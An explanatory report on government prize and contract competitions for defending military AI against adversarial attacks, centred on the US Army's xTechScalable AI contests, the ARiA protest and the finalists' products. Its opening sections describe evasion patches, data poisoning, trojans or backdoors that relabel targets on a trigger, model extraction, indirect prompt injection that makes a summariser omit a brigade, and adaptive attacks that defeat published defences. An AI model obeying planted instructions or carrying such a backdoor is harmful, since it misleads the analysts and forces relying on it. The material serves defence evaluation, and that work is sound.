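# Government challenge competitions for defending military AI against adversarial attacks: what they have produced

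## Adversarial attacks on military AI, and what a challenge competition is

An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates an AI system's inputs, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to make the system fail or leak information. Armed forces want AI to pick out vehicles in aerial images, classify sonar contacts and summarise intelligence reports, and opponents have a reason to make it get each of these wrong. US defence and intelligence agencies pay for research on protections through ordinary contracts. They also run challenge competitions, which are open calls where a government states a problem and rewards the best entries with prizes, a place in a ranking or the right to bid for a contract.

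Testing matters more here than in some other branches of security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that widely used machine-learning methods have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers rely on. People adopt most defences because they appear to work, so how far a defence can be trusted depends heavily on who tested it and how.

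### Five attacks and where they strike

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. Suppose an enemy wants to hide a truck from a drone whose detector draws boxes around vehicles. The attacker takes a copy of the detector, or a similar one, and pastes a patch of random colours onto many photographs of trucks. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the detector's confidence, adjusts the pixels to lower that confidence, and repeats. Varying the distance, angle and lighting during this process makes the patch more likely to work when printed and fixed to a real truck. The precedents that Vassilev and colleagues describe are civilian, such as black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. They say object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the attack must work on several candidate boxes at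 different scales.

Evasion attacks happen after a model is deployed, when the defender can inspect the incoming image and the model's output. The defender can also prepare the model beforehand by training it on attacked images with their correct labels (adversarial training), though this usually lowers its accuracy on clean images somewhat.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. In a December 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site, Shaza Arif gives the example of a sonar classifier that becomes worse at telling friendly ships from hostile ones after its training data is poisoned. In the simplest version, the attacker flips labels so that recordings of a hostile ship are marked as friendly. Ordinary performance checks reveal poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but poisoning aimed at a few targets is much harder to notice because the model still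 does well on everything else. Defenders who have the training data can look for outliers, trace where records came from and remove samples that make the model worse, but those who bought only the finished model cannot.

A trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The standard military example comes from *TrojAI*, a fact sheet from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A model that uses fatigues to tell possible soldiers from civilians could carry a trojan that makes it label anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian. A good trigger is rare in normal use and under the attacker's control. Without the trigger, the model answers correctly, so ordinary acceptance tests do not detect the trojan.

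The attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning the training data so that the patch always goes with the label "civilian", by editing the weights directly, or by changing the model's architecture. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) cite successful attacks that corrupted 1% of the training data, and in some settings as little as 0.005%. The attacker must then show the model the trigger in the field. Before that happens, the defender can check the finished model for oddities in its weights or search for an input pattern that reliably flips its answers. Reese and colleagues say they concentrate on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

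The U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI Component-Specific Proposal Instructions* (2024) list data poisoning, trojans and label contamination as attacks that can succeed without breaching the Defense Department's secure systems, because developers train and retrain models on data of unknown origin.

Model extraction means building an approximate copy of a deployed model by querying it. An opponent who captures a drone, or otherwise gains access to its recognition software, can feed the software images, record its answers and train a substitute on the pairs. The substitute will not match the original exactly, but it can perform similarly. That is often enough, because extraction is usually a step towards another attack. For example, the attacker can design an adversarial patch against the substitute, whose inner workings are fully visible, and then use it against the original. Defenders can log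 queries, limit their number and look for suspicious patterns, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers get round such limits. A captured device may also send its owner no query log.

Prompt injection is an attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on software agents that use them. For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise a batch of documents, one of which contains an instruction, planted by an enemy, to omit every mention of a particular brigade. The model receives the request and the documents as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between instructions and data, so it may leave the brigade out of the summary. This is indirect prompt injection, because a third party planted the text; in the direct form, the attacker is the user. Researchers have made models suppress sources and produce false summaries in this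 way. The attack happens while the model is in use, when a defender can filter incoming documents, check outputs and restrict what the model has permission to do. Since no current filter stops every injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the surrounding system on the assumption that some will get through.

### Adaptive attacks

In the truck example, with numbers invented for illustration, a detector finds the truck in each of 100 photographs. The enemy's patch hides it in 90 of them, an attack success rate of 90%. The defender then adds a filter that blanks out any small area of dense, high-contrast texture, and tests again with the same patch. The patch hides the truck in 3 photographs, and the defender reports that the filter has cut attack success from 90% to 3%.

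The report is accurate but nearly useless, because an attacker who learns about the filter can design a larger, smoother patch whose contrast stays below the filter's threshold. The AI then fails to detect the truck in 84 photographs, even though the filter has not changed since it scored 3%.

Let $s$ be the detector's confidence that a truck is present, $x \oplus p$ the photograph $x$ with patch $p$ added, and $D$ the filter. The original attacker chose $p$ to minimise the average of $s(x \oplus p)$. The new attacker includes the filter in the calculation and minimises the average of $s(D(x \oplus p))$.

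An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an early paper on broken defences, requires the defender to specify the defence completely before the attacker builds the attack. The attacker is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do). If the defender then patches the defence, the attacker gets another turn.

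The same paper recommends counting an attack on an image as successful if any of the methods tested fools the model. Suppose three attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images, and never on the same image. Reporting only the strongest attack would give a success rate of 30%, but the accurate figure is 90%, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

An adaptive attacker does not need full knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights; in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that browse the web, assumes black-box access. Its adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries to the defended agent and uses the responses as feedback, while its non-adaptive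 attacker uses one fixed pop-up and landing page without knowing the defence.

The gap between the invented 3% and 84% is realistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

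A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was unskilled or stopped too soon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, therefore treats the result of an adaptive attack as an upper bound on a defence's robustness, which may be lower. It also includes a check for weak attacks. If the attacker can distort the image as much as they like, the model's accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and its low success rate is little evidence that the defence works. Mathematical guarantees exist for some narrow cases. For example, randomised smoothing certifies a classifier's answers against changes to the input up to a set size, but only for some of the test samples.

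### Four ways to pay for a defence

Governments pay for defences through several legal instruments, and these differ in ways that affect what anyone learns about the product.

| Instrument | Who may enter | What the agency judges | Who pays for the work | What the winner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agency announcement | Usually any capable firm, university or laboratory, often in teams | A research proposal | The government | A funded research contract |
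| SBIR contract | Small firms; in the Army's case, up to 500 employees including affiliates | A written proposal, with evidence of feasibility where the firm skips the first phase | The government, up to a ceiling | A research contract and a path to follow-on work |
| Prototype agreement | Firms of any size, on terms that favour companies new to defence work | A proposed prototype, and later the prototype itself | The government, sometimes with a share from the company | An agreement outside the usual procurement rules, with possible production to follow |
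| Cash prize | Whoever the contest rules admit | Whatever the rules name | The entrant, in advance | Money, and sometimes the right to bid for a contract |

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) normally runs in phases, from a feasibility study to a prototype and then to further development. A firm with more mature technology can sometimes go "direct to phase II" if it documents that it has already done equivalent feasibility work. The U.S. Army's xTechScalable AI contest, which sought defences against adversarial attacks, offered fixed-price direct to phase II contracts of up to $2 million over 18 months, with payments tied to milestones. Firms supplied their own feasibility evidence, which could include test data.

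Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code authorises prototype agreements. Normally, a non-profit research institution or a company that is not a traditional defence contractor must play a significant part. Otherwise, the participants may have to pay at least a third of the cost. The agency can award a production contract without a further competition if it held one at the start and the prototype succeeds.

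Agencies can also combine these instruments. The Army published its SBIR topic under a broad agency announcement and accepted proposals only from winners of the prize contest. In *ARiA* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests over federal contract awards, accepted jurisdiction over a complaint about the contest's first round because success in that round was a condition of competing for the contract. It then dismissed the complaint on other grounds. In 2013, GAO had declined to hear a complaint about a Federal Trade Commission prize that led to no contract. A losing entrant may therefore be able to protest to GAO, but only if winning the prize is a condition of competing for a contract.

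### Three kinds of contest

How much a contest result reveals about a defence depends more on what the judges assessed than on the contest's legal form. In a proposal contest, judges read a paper or hear a pitch. xTechScalable AI worked this way, so a win shows that a plan persuaded its reviewers. In a code contest, entrants submit working software and an evaluator runs it, ideally in a hidden test on models or data the entrants have never seen. In an attack contest, the organisers supply a system and entrants try to break it. This tests the defence, but the prize goes to the attackers. Nasr and colleagues held an attack contest online with more than 500 participants.

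Two US programmes fit these categories imperfectly. For TrojAI, which sought ways to detect trojans, IARPA selected and paid research teams after a broad agency announcement in May 2019, and outsiders could also submit detectors for scoring on an open leaderboard. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was a contract programme with no contest, but it is a useful comparison because it pursued similar defences without prizes.

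### What counts as evidence that a defence holds up

Procurement records and firms' and agencies' own accounts show that money was paid and that someone found a proposal convincing, but they can't establish an attack success rate unless somebody measured one. A hidden test by a government evaluator is much stronger evidence, because entrants cannot tune their software to the answers. It still covers only the attacks the evaluator thought to include, and it is adaptive only if the evaluator designs new attacks against that particular defence. Independent researchers do design such attacks, though often against published methods, which may differ from what a company sells. Red-teaming a working system, in which testers attack it as an adversary would, also covers the cameras, operators and procedures around the model, but few or no successful attacks may reflect a short exercise or a weak team.

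A convincing claim that a defence works would therefore need to include the threat model, the success rate of adaptive attacks by people who neither built nor sell the defence, and the system's performance on ordinary inputs. The last is needed because a detector that reports a truck in every photograph would never miss one behind a patch, but would be useless to an army.

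## How defence prize contests choose their winners

The US Army's xTech programme has run prize contests since 2018, mostly to attract companies that don't usually sell to the armed forces. *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024) reports that in late 2023 Young Bang, a senior civilian in the Army's acquisition office, asked the programme's director, Matt Willis, to use such contests to spread AI through the Army. Bang wanted to adopt commercial AI, and he named poisoned data sets, adversarial attacks and trojans among the obstacles. On 19 December 2023 the Army announced the first xTechScalable AI contest, for small US firms with ways of protecting AI from attack.

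### What the Army asked for

The U.S. Army's *DoD 24.4 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Annual Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2024), which contains the bidding instructions for the contest's last round, called for "comprehensive models capable of defending against universal AI threat vectors". A threat vector is a route by which an attacker can reach a system. Taken literally, the Army wanted a product that would stop printed patches, flipped labels, trojans and whatever attackers come up with next. Officials explained that they already knew of defences against particular kinds of attack but wanted something broader that could keep up as the attacks changed.

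It is hard for a small firm, or any other entrant, to defend against both tampered training data and physical attacks. A filter on incoming images can't find wrong labels that an attacker has put in the training data, and even if that data is checked, someone can still attach an adversarial patch to a truck.

The same instructions list five needs to which the Army would give priority, and these are much narrower:

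- systematic methods for testing how well security products protect AI models;
- checks that training data is neither poisoned nor inaccurate (the printed text has "positioned", presumably a slip for "poisoned");
- continuous monitoring to keep a model's development secure throughout its life;
- better assurance of code, data, labels and the process of labelling;
- better telemetry, meaning automatic records of what data passes through each module of the software that trains a model.

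Four of the five priorities are mainly about how people build and maintain a model. A firm could propose work on any adversarial problem that called for scalable AI techniques, but a defence against evasion patches would not have clearly fit any of the priorities, except perhaps testing.

In the testing item, the Army asked entrants for ways to measure whether AI defences work, which suggests it had no settled method of its own at the time. That may be part of the reason the contest didn't measure how well any defences worked. The topic also leaves out the model to protect, the threat model and the target attack success rate that a measurement would need. Two firms could therefore both claim to meet it with products that had nothing in common.

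### From 133 papers to four bidders

Firms had 30 days, over Christmas and New Year, to submit a concept white paper through Valid Eval, an online tool for collecting and scoring entries. The xTech programme had used the tool in 30 competitions since 2019. The Army had 133 valid papers by the closing date of 18 January 2024, and on 15 February it told at least one firm that it had lost. The table shows the stages of the contest, based on GAO's account and Volkwine's figure for the prize money. The percentages are calculated from these sources.

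| Stage | Firms | Share of the previous stage | Share of all entrants | Money on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 133 | | 100% | None |
| Admitted to round two | 8 | 6% | 6% | $10,000 each |
| Admitted to bid for a contract | Up to 4 | Up to 50% | Up to 3% | A further cash prize |
| SBIR contract | Up to 4 | Depends on the bids | Up to 3% | Up to $2 million each |

The Army offered up to $370,000 in prizes and up to $8 million in contracts, though it may have paid less. At those maximums, prizes made up about 4% of the money. Eight awards of $10,000 total $80,000, which leaves up to $290,000 in prizes for the second round, or $72,500 each if four firms split it equally.

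The prize was a small part of what a firm stood to gain. Averaged over all 133 entrants, the maximum prize money comes to about $2,800 a firm and the maximum contract money to about $60,000. The contract money has to pay for 18 months of work, while a firm can spend a prize as it likes. For most entrants, the sensible reason to take part was the right to bid for a contract.

GAO reports only the outcome of the second round, so it is unclear how the judges compared the eight firms. An earlier xTech contest gives some idea of the programme's usual format. In the 2021 xTechGlobal AI Challenge, open to firms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the U.S. Army planned to give each finalist 20 minutes to pitch to a panel of specialists and 10 minutes to answer questions.

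The third round returned to written proposals. Each bidder could submit up to five pages on feasibility, ten pages of technical proposal and eight slides on how it would sell the product. The technical proposal had to explain, among other things, what the firm was trying to do, what was new about it and what might go wrong. Engineers or scientists would then judge each proposal without ranking it against the others. Selection didn't guarantee a contract, because a contracting officer still had to accept the price.

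Firms couldn't base their feasibility documents on work that the federal government had paid for through an earlier SBIR contract. The rule presumably exists to stop firms from selling the same research twice, but here it could also have kept out some of the better evidence, such as results from thorough tests of a defence under those earlier contracts.

None of the published accounts of these three rounds describes anyone testing a defence against an attack. GAO's decision, the bidding instructions and Volkwine's article mention papers, selections, prizes and feedback. A judge may have asked for a demonstration in private. Some firms may also have included results from their own tests of attacks on their products, but the Army had no stated plan to repeat those tests before awarding a contract.

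Trials were to come after the contract. The instructions require a prototype that a soldier can operate easily, and the Army would give it to selected units to evaluate. A later phase would include evaluation in a realistic field environment. Soldiers can judge whether a tool is slow, confusing or useful, but they are unlikely to find out whether it stops a poisoning attack unless somebody poisons the data. The instructions do not mention an attacking team.

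### What the six criteria can measure

The judges scored the white papers under six headings: introduction, problem/solution, potential for impact, technology and concept viability, company viability, and proposal quality. GAO does not say how much each heading counted.

Three of the six criteria are mainly about the document or the firm. A clear introduction and a well-made proposal make the judges' work easier and may indicate how carefully the firm works. Company viability matters to a buyer who will need updates in five years. A firm could score full marks on all three even if its defence would fail against a competent attacker.

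"Potential for impact" depends on what the Army needs, which an Army reader may know better than the entrant does. If a firm offers to detect mislabelled sonar recordings, for example, a reader from a programme that trains sonar models can say whether mislabelling is a real problem there and how much trouble it causes. It makes sense to settle this on paper before anyone spends $2 million.

The remaining two headings, "problem/solution" and "technology and concept viability", come closest to covering whether the defence works. From a few pages, a specialist may be able to tell that the firm has misunderstood the attack, assumed access to training data that the Army doesn't have, or proposed a method that researchers broke years ago. The specialist can't work out an attack success rate from those pages. A good judge might suspect that an attacker could get round the texture filter in the earlier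 truck example, but someone would have to make the new patch and test it to learn how often it works.

Judges can therefore use papers to reject bad ideas much better than to rank plausible ones. This contest required ranking because 133 papers competed for eight places, and most of the decisions that mattered were probably between plausible proposals.

### The ARiA protest

ARiA, a small firm in Madison, Virginia, finished 20th, in the top 15% of entrants but 12 places below the cutoff. The Army sent it the result on 15 February 2024 with a detailed feedback report from Valid Eval. ARiA filed a protest with GAO the same day, without a lawyer, and later added two supplementary protests.

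Its main complaint was that the judges' scores for its paper varied so widely that they were statistically indistinguishable from random numbers. It called Valid Eval "an invalid test instrument", said the judges were not competent, and asked GAO to consider measures of interrater reliability, which show how closely different judges agree on the same entries. It also alleged that Valid Eval's role as an outside contractor advising the Army might create a conflict of interest.

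#### Why GAO took the case

The Army first argued that GAO lacked jurisdiction over ARiA's protest. GAO's authority covers the award or proposed award of contracts. The Army said that the first two rounds led to cash prizes under one statute and the third to contracts under another, so ARiA was protesting a prize rather than a contract.

GAO invited the Small Business Administration (SBA), which oversees SBIR, to comment. The SBA disagreed with the Army, saying that the first two rounds worked like the stage of an ordinary procurement in which an agency eliminates the weaker bidders. GAO accepted this reasoning and did not dismiss the case.

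The law on SBIR forbids agencies to use invitations, pre-screening or pre-selection to decide which firms may compete for a phase II contract. The SBA suggested that the Army could be breaking this law if the prize rounds were separate from the procurement, as the Army claimed, because it would then be admitting firms to the contract round by invitation. The problem would not arise if all three rounds formed a single procurement, open at the start to every eligible small firm. GAO did not decide the question because it dismissed the protest for other reasons.

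#### Why GAO dismissed it

A firm that objects to the terms of a competition must protest before the deadline for entries. The announcement had said that the Army would use Valid Eval, and entrants had to go through its registration page. GAO therefore treated ARiA's objection to the tool as a challenge to the contest's rules, which ARiA should have made by 18 January. ARiA replied that it had learned the important details only during the protest, but GAO answered that a protester can't wait for perfect knowledge before objecting.

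ARiA's remaining complaint was about its own ranking. GAO found that the firm had never explained what its paper proposed, how it met the six criteria or what scores it should have received. ARiA said that a rational evaluation might well have put it in the top eight, but GAO didn't consider that enough. GAO also presumes that officials act in good faith, and ARiA had offered no convincing proof that they hadn't.

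Together, the two grounds make it hard for any entrant to argue that the whole ranking in such a contest is random, though a firm can still argue after the result that the judges misread its own paper. The evidence that judges disagree is in the scores, which a firm sees only after the deadline for challenging the scoring method has passed. ARiA was in a slightly better position than most because it had received the same kind of report from an earlier xTech contest, though GAO said it considers each procurement separately.

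#### What a ruling on reliability would have needed

GAO did not decide whether the scores were reliable. It read the full record in private, but its decision omits the scores and the number of judges for each paper, so readers can't use it to assess the scores' reliability themselves.

The calculation itself is standard. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variation that comes from judges scoring the same paper differently. If $k$ judges read each paper and the organisers average their scores, the reliability of the average is

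$$R = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}$$

If ARiA was right and the scores were random, $\sigma_p^2$ is zero and so is $R$. If the judges agree perfectly, $R$ is 1.

In a hypothetical contest, three judges read each paper, and real differences between papers account for 30% of the variation in a single judge's scores. The judges would often disagree sharply, and a firm might well think its own three scores arbitrary. Yet $R$ would be $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7/3)$, or about 0.56, so the ranking would contain real information, along with many errors. If merit and error both follow a bell curve, a paper that deserved fourth place out of 133 would have roughly a 44% chance of finishing in the top eight, and one that deserved 20th place about a 12% chance.

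So wide disagreement over one paper is weak evidence for ARiA's claim. A proper test would need every judge's scores for many papers. The Army had an analysis report on the whole contest and could have had someone run that test.

A high value of $R$ would mean that the judges tended to like the same papers. It wouldn't show that the winners' defences work, because judges can agree about a proposal and all be wrong about whether its defence would survive an attack.

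### The second contest

The Army launched xTechScalable AI 2 in March 2024, before the first contest had reached its contract round. It set a deadline of 17 May for white papers and offered up to $603,000 in prizes (U.S. Army, 2024). It ran the contest with the office responsible for Project Linchpin, an effort to build a secure, government-owned pipeline for developing and supplying AI to the Army.

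The U.S. Army's *ARMY SBIR 244 R10* sets out a contest with three topics, the first of which is automated tools for managing risk. The tools should identify and measure the ways an AI system might fail and suggest remedies, whether the system works on images, radar data, text or radio signals. The listed dangers include data poisoning, evasion, malware, deepfakes and model inversion (working out a model's private training data from its answers). The Army wanted the tools to spare soldiers from checking each model by hand, and it said that tests of the finished tools would draw on Army use cases.

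The second topic, testing and evaluation, covers the quality of training data and labels, the computing power a model needs, and its robustness. Robustness here means performance on extreme inputs or noisy data, which differs from robustness to attack. A detector may work well despite rain, blur and dust on the lens and still fail on a patch designed to exploit its weaknesses. The suggested measurements for this topic include speed, accuracy and model size, but not attack success rate.

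For the third topic, which is unrelated to attacks on AI, the Army wanted an algorithm that groups enemy vehicles into units, because the map becomes unreadable when sensors report hundreds of vehicles. The algorithm should group three or four tanks as an armoured platoon and should not place the middle of a platoon in a lake.

A firm could therefore win xTechScalable AI 2 without offering any protection against adversarial attacks. Anyone who counts the winners of both contests as suppliers of such defences without checking what each firm proposed will overcount.

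The second contest was also somewhat easier to win. Comanse (2024), in *XTECH SCALABLE AI 2 COMPETITION*, reports more than 200 applications, from which the Army picked 16 teams and gave each $10,000. Bang met every team by video, and 12 went on to the final, where all of them won the right to bid for a contract. They made up at most 6% of applicants, compared with at most 3% in the first contest. The Army again eliminated most applicants at the white paper stage, which at most 8% passed, while three quarters of the remaining teams advanced after the video meetings.

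Winners could bid for either a six-month feasibility study worth up to $250,000 or a direct-to-Phase II contract worth up to $2 million. If all 12 had won feasibility studies at the full amount, the contracts would have totalled $3 million, and the maximum prize money would have been about 17% of the combined value of prizes and contracts. If all 12 had won Phase II contracts at the full amount, the contracts would have totalled $24 million, and the prize share would have been about 2%.

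The final took place in October 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, a large trade exhibition in Washington, where finalists could give live demonstrations. Protopia AI won the first prize of $100,000 for a platform meant to let AI systems use data securely. These demonstrations are the closest thing to a trial in the published accounts of either contest, but a company demonstrating its own product at an exhibition chooses the data and the conditions. Comanse mentions no attack on any of the products.

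### Calls in Britain and Australia

On 2 December 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence and Security Accelerator opened a £1 million competition on a related problem, building sensor systems that resist deception (Defence Online, 2025). It expected to fund two projects from May 2026 to December 2027. Each system's software should manage a network of surveillance sensors largely by itself and cope with opponents who hide or misrepresent what they are doing.

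Deception in this sense includes more than adversarial attacks. An army that parks an inflatable tank in a field is trying to fool any observer, human or machine, and doesn't need to know anything about an AI model. A defence that compares a camera image with a radar return might expose both the inflatable tank and a vehicle hidden by an evasion patch, since a patch made for a camera would not normally change the radar return. It would not protect against a trojan or a poisoned data set.

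The British call has stricter demonstration requirements than the American ones. Bidders must propose a system they can demonstrate on real sensing networks by the end of the project, and it must use an open standard so that it can connect to other equipment. The defence ministry's laboratory plans to include the winners' systems in a large demonstration. The usefulness of the result will depend on whether anyone there tries to deceive the sensors, and how skilfully. Projects are due to run until the end of 2027, so it is too early to tell whether this approach produces better defences.

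The Alan Turing Institute's *Call for proposals*, a smaller British effort, invited experts from universities and industry to help write a report on the weaknesses of machine-learning models in defence, but offered no prize for the best defensive technique. The report was to guide further research and start a collection of defensive techniques and open-source software.

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and Office of National Intelligence offered a fixed A$30,000 for each three-month project under the *Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making Initiative 2022* (2022). They expected to fund up to 50 projects across many questions, for a total of up to A$1.5 million. Applicants were mostly individuals, and a panel scored their proposals 40% on relevance, 40% on novelty, quality and feasibility, and 20% on expertise. Each successful applicant had to deliver a prototype and a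 report explaining it.

The laboratory published the 30 questions in full in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making 2022 Initiative Challenges* (2022). Question 4 is about adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems that detect malware, phishing and intrusions. Most research on such attacks has used images, and the laboratory wanted to know how much of it applies to these systems. For instance, an attacker can change a pixel slightly without anyone noticing, but changing a few bytes of a malicious program may stop it from running. This question is much narrower than "universal AI threat vectors", and one person could plausibly make some progress on it in three months, though they would be unlikely to produce a defence ready for use.

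Scoring works differently for number 21 on the same list, which pays a team to enter the CAGE challenge, an international contest in which software agents defend a simulated computer network. The defending agent can analyse machines, remove malware, restore systems from backup and set up decoys. The organisers run it against an attacking agent that scans the network, breaks into machines and tries to gain more control. The defender's score depends on how well it keeps the attacker out and how much its own actions disrupt ordinary users. Counting disruption stops a team from winning with an agent that simply shuts everything down.

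In CAGE, AI defends a computer network against attack, so its results are of little help in protecting a vehicle detector from an adversarial patch. CAGE does show that a defence laboratory can score entries by running them against an opponent, if it has a simulator and a clear definition of success. Australia still used proposals to choose the team it paid to enter, as Britain did for its sensor projects.

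### What prizes are good for

Supporters of prize contests say that they bring in new firms, move quickly and cost little to enter. The last claim is the easiest to accept. A company could enter xTechScalable AI with a white paper on a standard template, and only the winners had to prepare cost breakdowns, certifications and a full proposal. This must have saved the 125 firms eliminated in the first round a good deal of work. The U.S. Army's *ACCELERATING THE ARMY’S AI STRATEGY* also describes the prizes as "non-dilutive", which means that winners don't give up shares in their company in return for the money.

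There is less evidence on new entrants. The U.S. Army says in *xTechSearch 9 advances finalists powering defense and commercial impact* that many finalists in that contest, a different xTech contest, were dealing with the Defense Department for the first time. "Many" could mean a third of them or nearly all. At least two firms in the AI contests were returning entrants. ARiA had entered an xTech contest before, and Latent AI (2024) described its success in xTechScalable AI 2 as its second xTech win, after one in December 2023 that led to an SBIR contract. Two firms are too few to generalise from, and a returning firm may have been a newcomer when it first entered. A count of winners with no earlier defence contract would be more useful than these examples.

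ARiA received its notice 58 days after the first contest was announced. The Army planned to accept final proposals for the contract until 20 August 2024, eight months after the announcement, and told bidders to assume that work would start about 90 days after they submitted. On that schedule, a winner would begin in November, eleven months after the contest opened. This may still be quick for defence procurement, but winners receive the prize long before the money to pay for a product.

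The Army also reaches small firms in other ways. *Army invests nearly $50 million in artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Smoot, 2024) describes an ordinary open call for AI proposals that put about six times as much into small and non-traditional businesses as the $8 million in contracts the first contest could have awarded. Volkwine gives a projection that the Army's SBIR spending on AI would exceed $105 million in the 2025 fiscal year, when contracts from the first contest were due to start. The contest's $8 million would be less than 8% of that. Prize contests may be a good way to find firms that would never answer an ordinary call, but they are a small part of the Army's AI spending.

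The objection that a proposal does not test a defence applies most to people who treat a win as proof that the defence works. The Army was buying up to 18 months of development, and it makes sense to choose a development project partly on the quality of the idea and the team. If the first contest had required finished software, some firms with good ideas but no product would have stayed away, perhaps including some of the new entrants the programme exists to attract.

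Testing all the entries would also have been difficult because the request was so broad. A telemetry tool, a label checker and a trojan detector can't be compared using the same score. IARPA could run its entrants' code in the TrojAI contest because every entrant had to determine whether a given model contained a trojan. Organisers of a contest about "universal" threats would have to split it into several contests to score entries this way.

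Some of the Army's five needs, such as the checks on training data, would be easy to test separately. In another example with invented numbers, an evaluator collects 100,000 vehicle images, secretly changes 1,000 of the labels and runs each firm's tool on the result. One tool finds 900 of the changed labels, so the firm can truthfully say that it catches 90% of them. But the tool also flags 5,000 correct labels, so only about 15% of its warnings are real. A judge reading a white paper might see the first figure and not think to ask about the second. This test would be fairly cheap, and the evaluator could use it on all the label checkers in the contest. Adaptive attacks on a defence against patches would cost more, because skilled people would have to study each product, but they could do this for a handful of finalists.

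Other xTech contests have moved slightly in this direction. In the xTech AI Grand Challenge, which concerned data preparation rather than attacks, finalists received $35,000 each to develop prototypes, according to the U.S. Army's *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*. The U.S. Army's *Army Seeks Novel Autonomous Ground and Launched Effects Solutions* describes a contest for ground robots, opened in December 2025, that goes further. Firms submit a four-page paper and a five-minute video, and up to 15 of them receive $25,000 and an invitation to a live experiment run by the Army. Entering still requires little from firms, and the Army can see the equipment operate before it picks the final winners.

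The xTechScalable AI contests had no such stage, but the Army could still add a test later. Under an SBIR contract, the Army and each firm agree on the milestones that trigger payments. One milestone could require an outside team to spend several weeks attacking the prototype, with full knowledge of the defence, and report how often its attacks succeed. The rules of both contests would have allowed this but did not require it.

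## What the winning companies offer and what the Army did with it

The two xTechScalable AI contests had 24 finalist entries, eight in the first and 16 in the second. They came from 22 firms, because Infleqtion and Latent AI were finalists in both. The U.S. Army published a sentence or two about each product, which is enough to sort them roughly by main purpose.

| Main purpose | First contest | Second contest |
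|---|---|---|
| Disguising data before a model processes it | | Protopia AI |
| Checking labels or recording changes to data | Quartus Engineering | Walacor |
| Scanning a model and its components | | Trail of Bits |
| Defending or monitoring a model in use | BlueRiSC, Eduworks, Infleqtion, Latent AI | R-DEX Systems |
| Testing models and assessing risk | Ad hoc Research | Credo AI, DynamoFL, Latent AI, Next Tier Concepts, Striveworks, Valkyrie Intelligence |
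| Other AI products | dMetrics, Expression Networks | Anaconda, Cenith Innovations, Infleqtion, Phoenix Operations Group, Pytho AI, Senix Robotics |

Six of the 24 descriptions include the claim that the product itself detects, blocks or counters attacks on AI. Four are of the first-contest entries from BlueRiSC, Eduworks, Infleqtion and Latent AI, and the other two are of products from Valkyrie and DynamoFL (now Dynamo AI). Infleqtion's entry, for example, protects AI that works out positions by combining several sources of data, so that a false signal in one should conflict with the rest.

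Three other products, from Ad hoc Research, Next Tier Concepts and Trail of Bits, look for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The products from Quartus and Walacor could make data poisoning harder, although their descriptions don't mention attackers. The remaining 13 entries deal with privacy, governance, ordinary performance or subjects unrelated to AI security.

None of the descriptions includes an attack success rate, and no independent red-team report on any of the 24 products appears to be public, so the count of six is based only on claims.

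The first contest's winners are harder to identify. The Army posted them on the xTech website in July 2024, but its magazine article lists only the eight finalists. Latent AI was probably not a winner, because its first xTech win came in a different contest, xTechPrime, and its second in xTechScalable AI 2.

Other public documents identify five of the second contest's 12 winners. Comanse names Protopia AI, while Latent AI and Senix Robotics announced their own wins. Dynamo AI and Striveworks later received contracts that only winners could bid for. Six of the 16 finalists worked on battlefield maps and plans, so at least two winners came from that group. One was Senix Robotics (2024), whose software helps intelligence analysts who have too much data to read.

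### Protopia AI's Stained Glass Transform

Protopia AI took first place in the second contest with a product for organisations that want to use a language model on computers they don't fully trust. A language model first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The server running the model normally does this, so it holds the readable prompt in its memory, where a dishonest administrator or an intruder might copy it.

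Stained Glass Transform moves the conversion to the data owner's side. According to WWT, a technology reseller, the software turns a prompt into "stochastic embeddings", numbers that include random variation, before the data leaves the owner's control. The server receives only these numbers, and the model works from them.

The random changes have to hide the text from people while leaving the model able to use it. CyberSecTools' *Protopia AI Stained Glass Engine*, a product directory entry, describes software that alters the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and lets users trade privacy against the model's usefulness. A simplified loss function of this kind (Protopia's own may differ) is

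$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{privacy}}$$

The first term grows when the model's answers get worse, and the second grows when the altered embeddings reveal more about the original text. A larger $\lambda$ gives more privacy and probably poorer answers, so a test at one setting can't show how well the product protects data at another.

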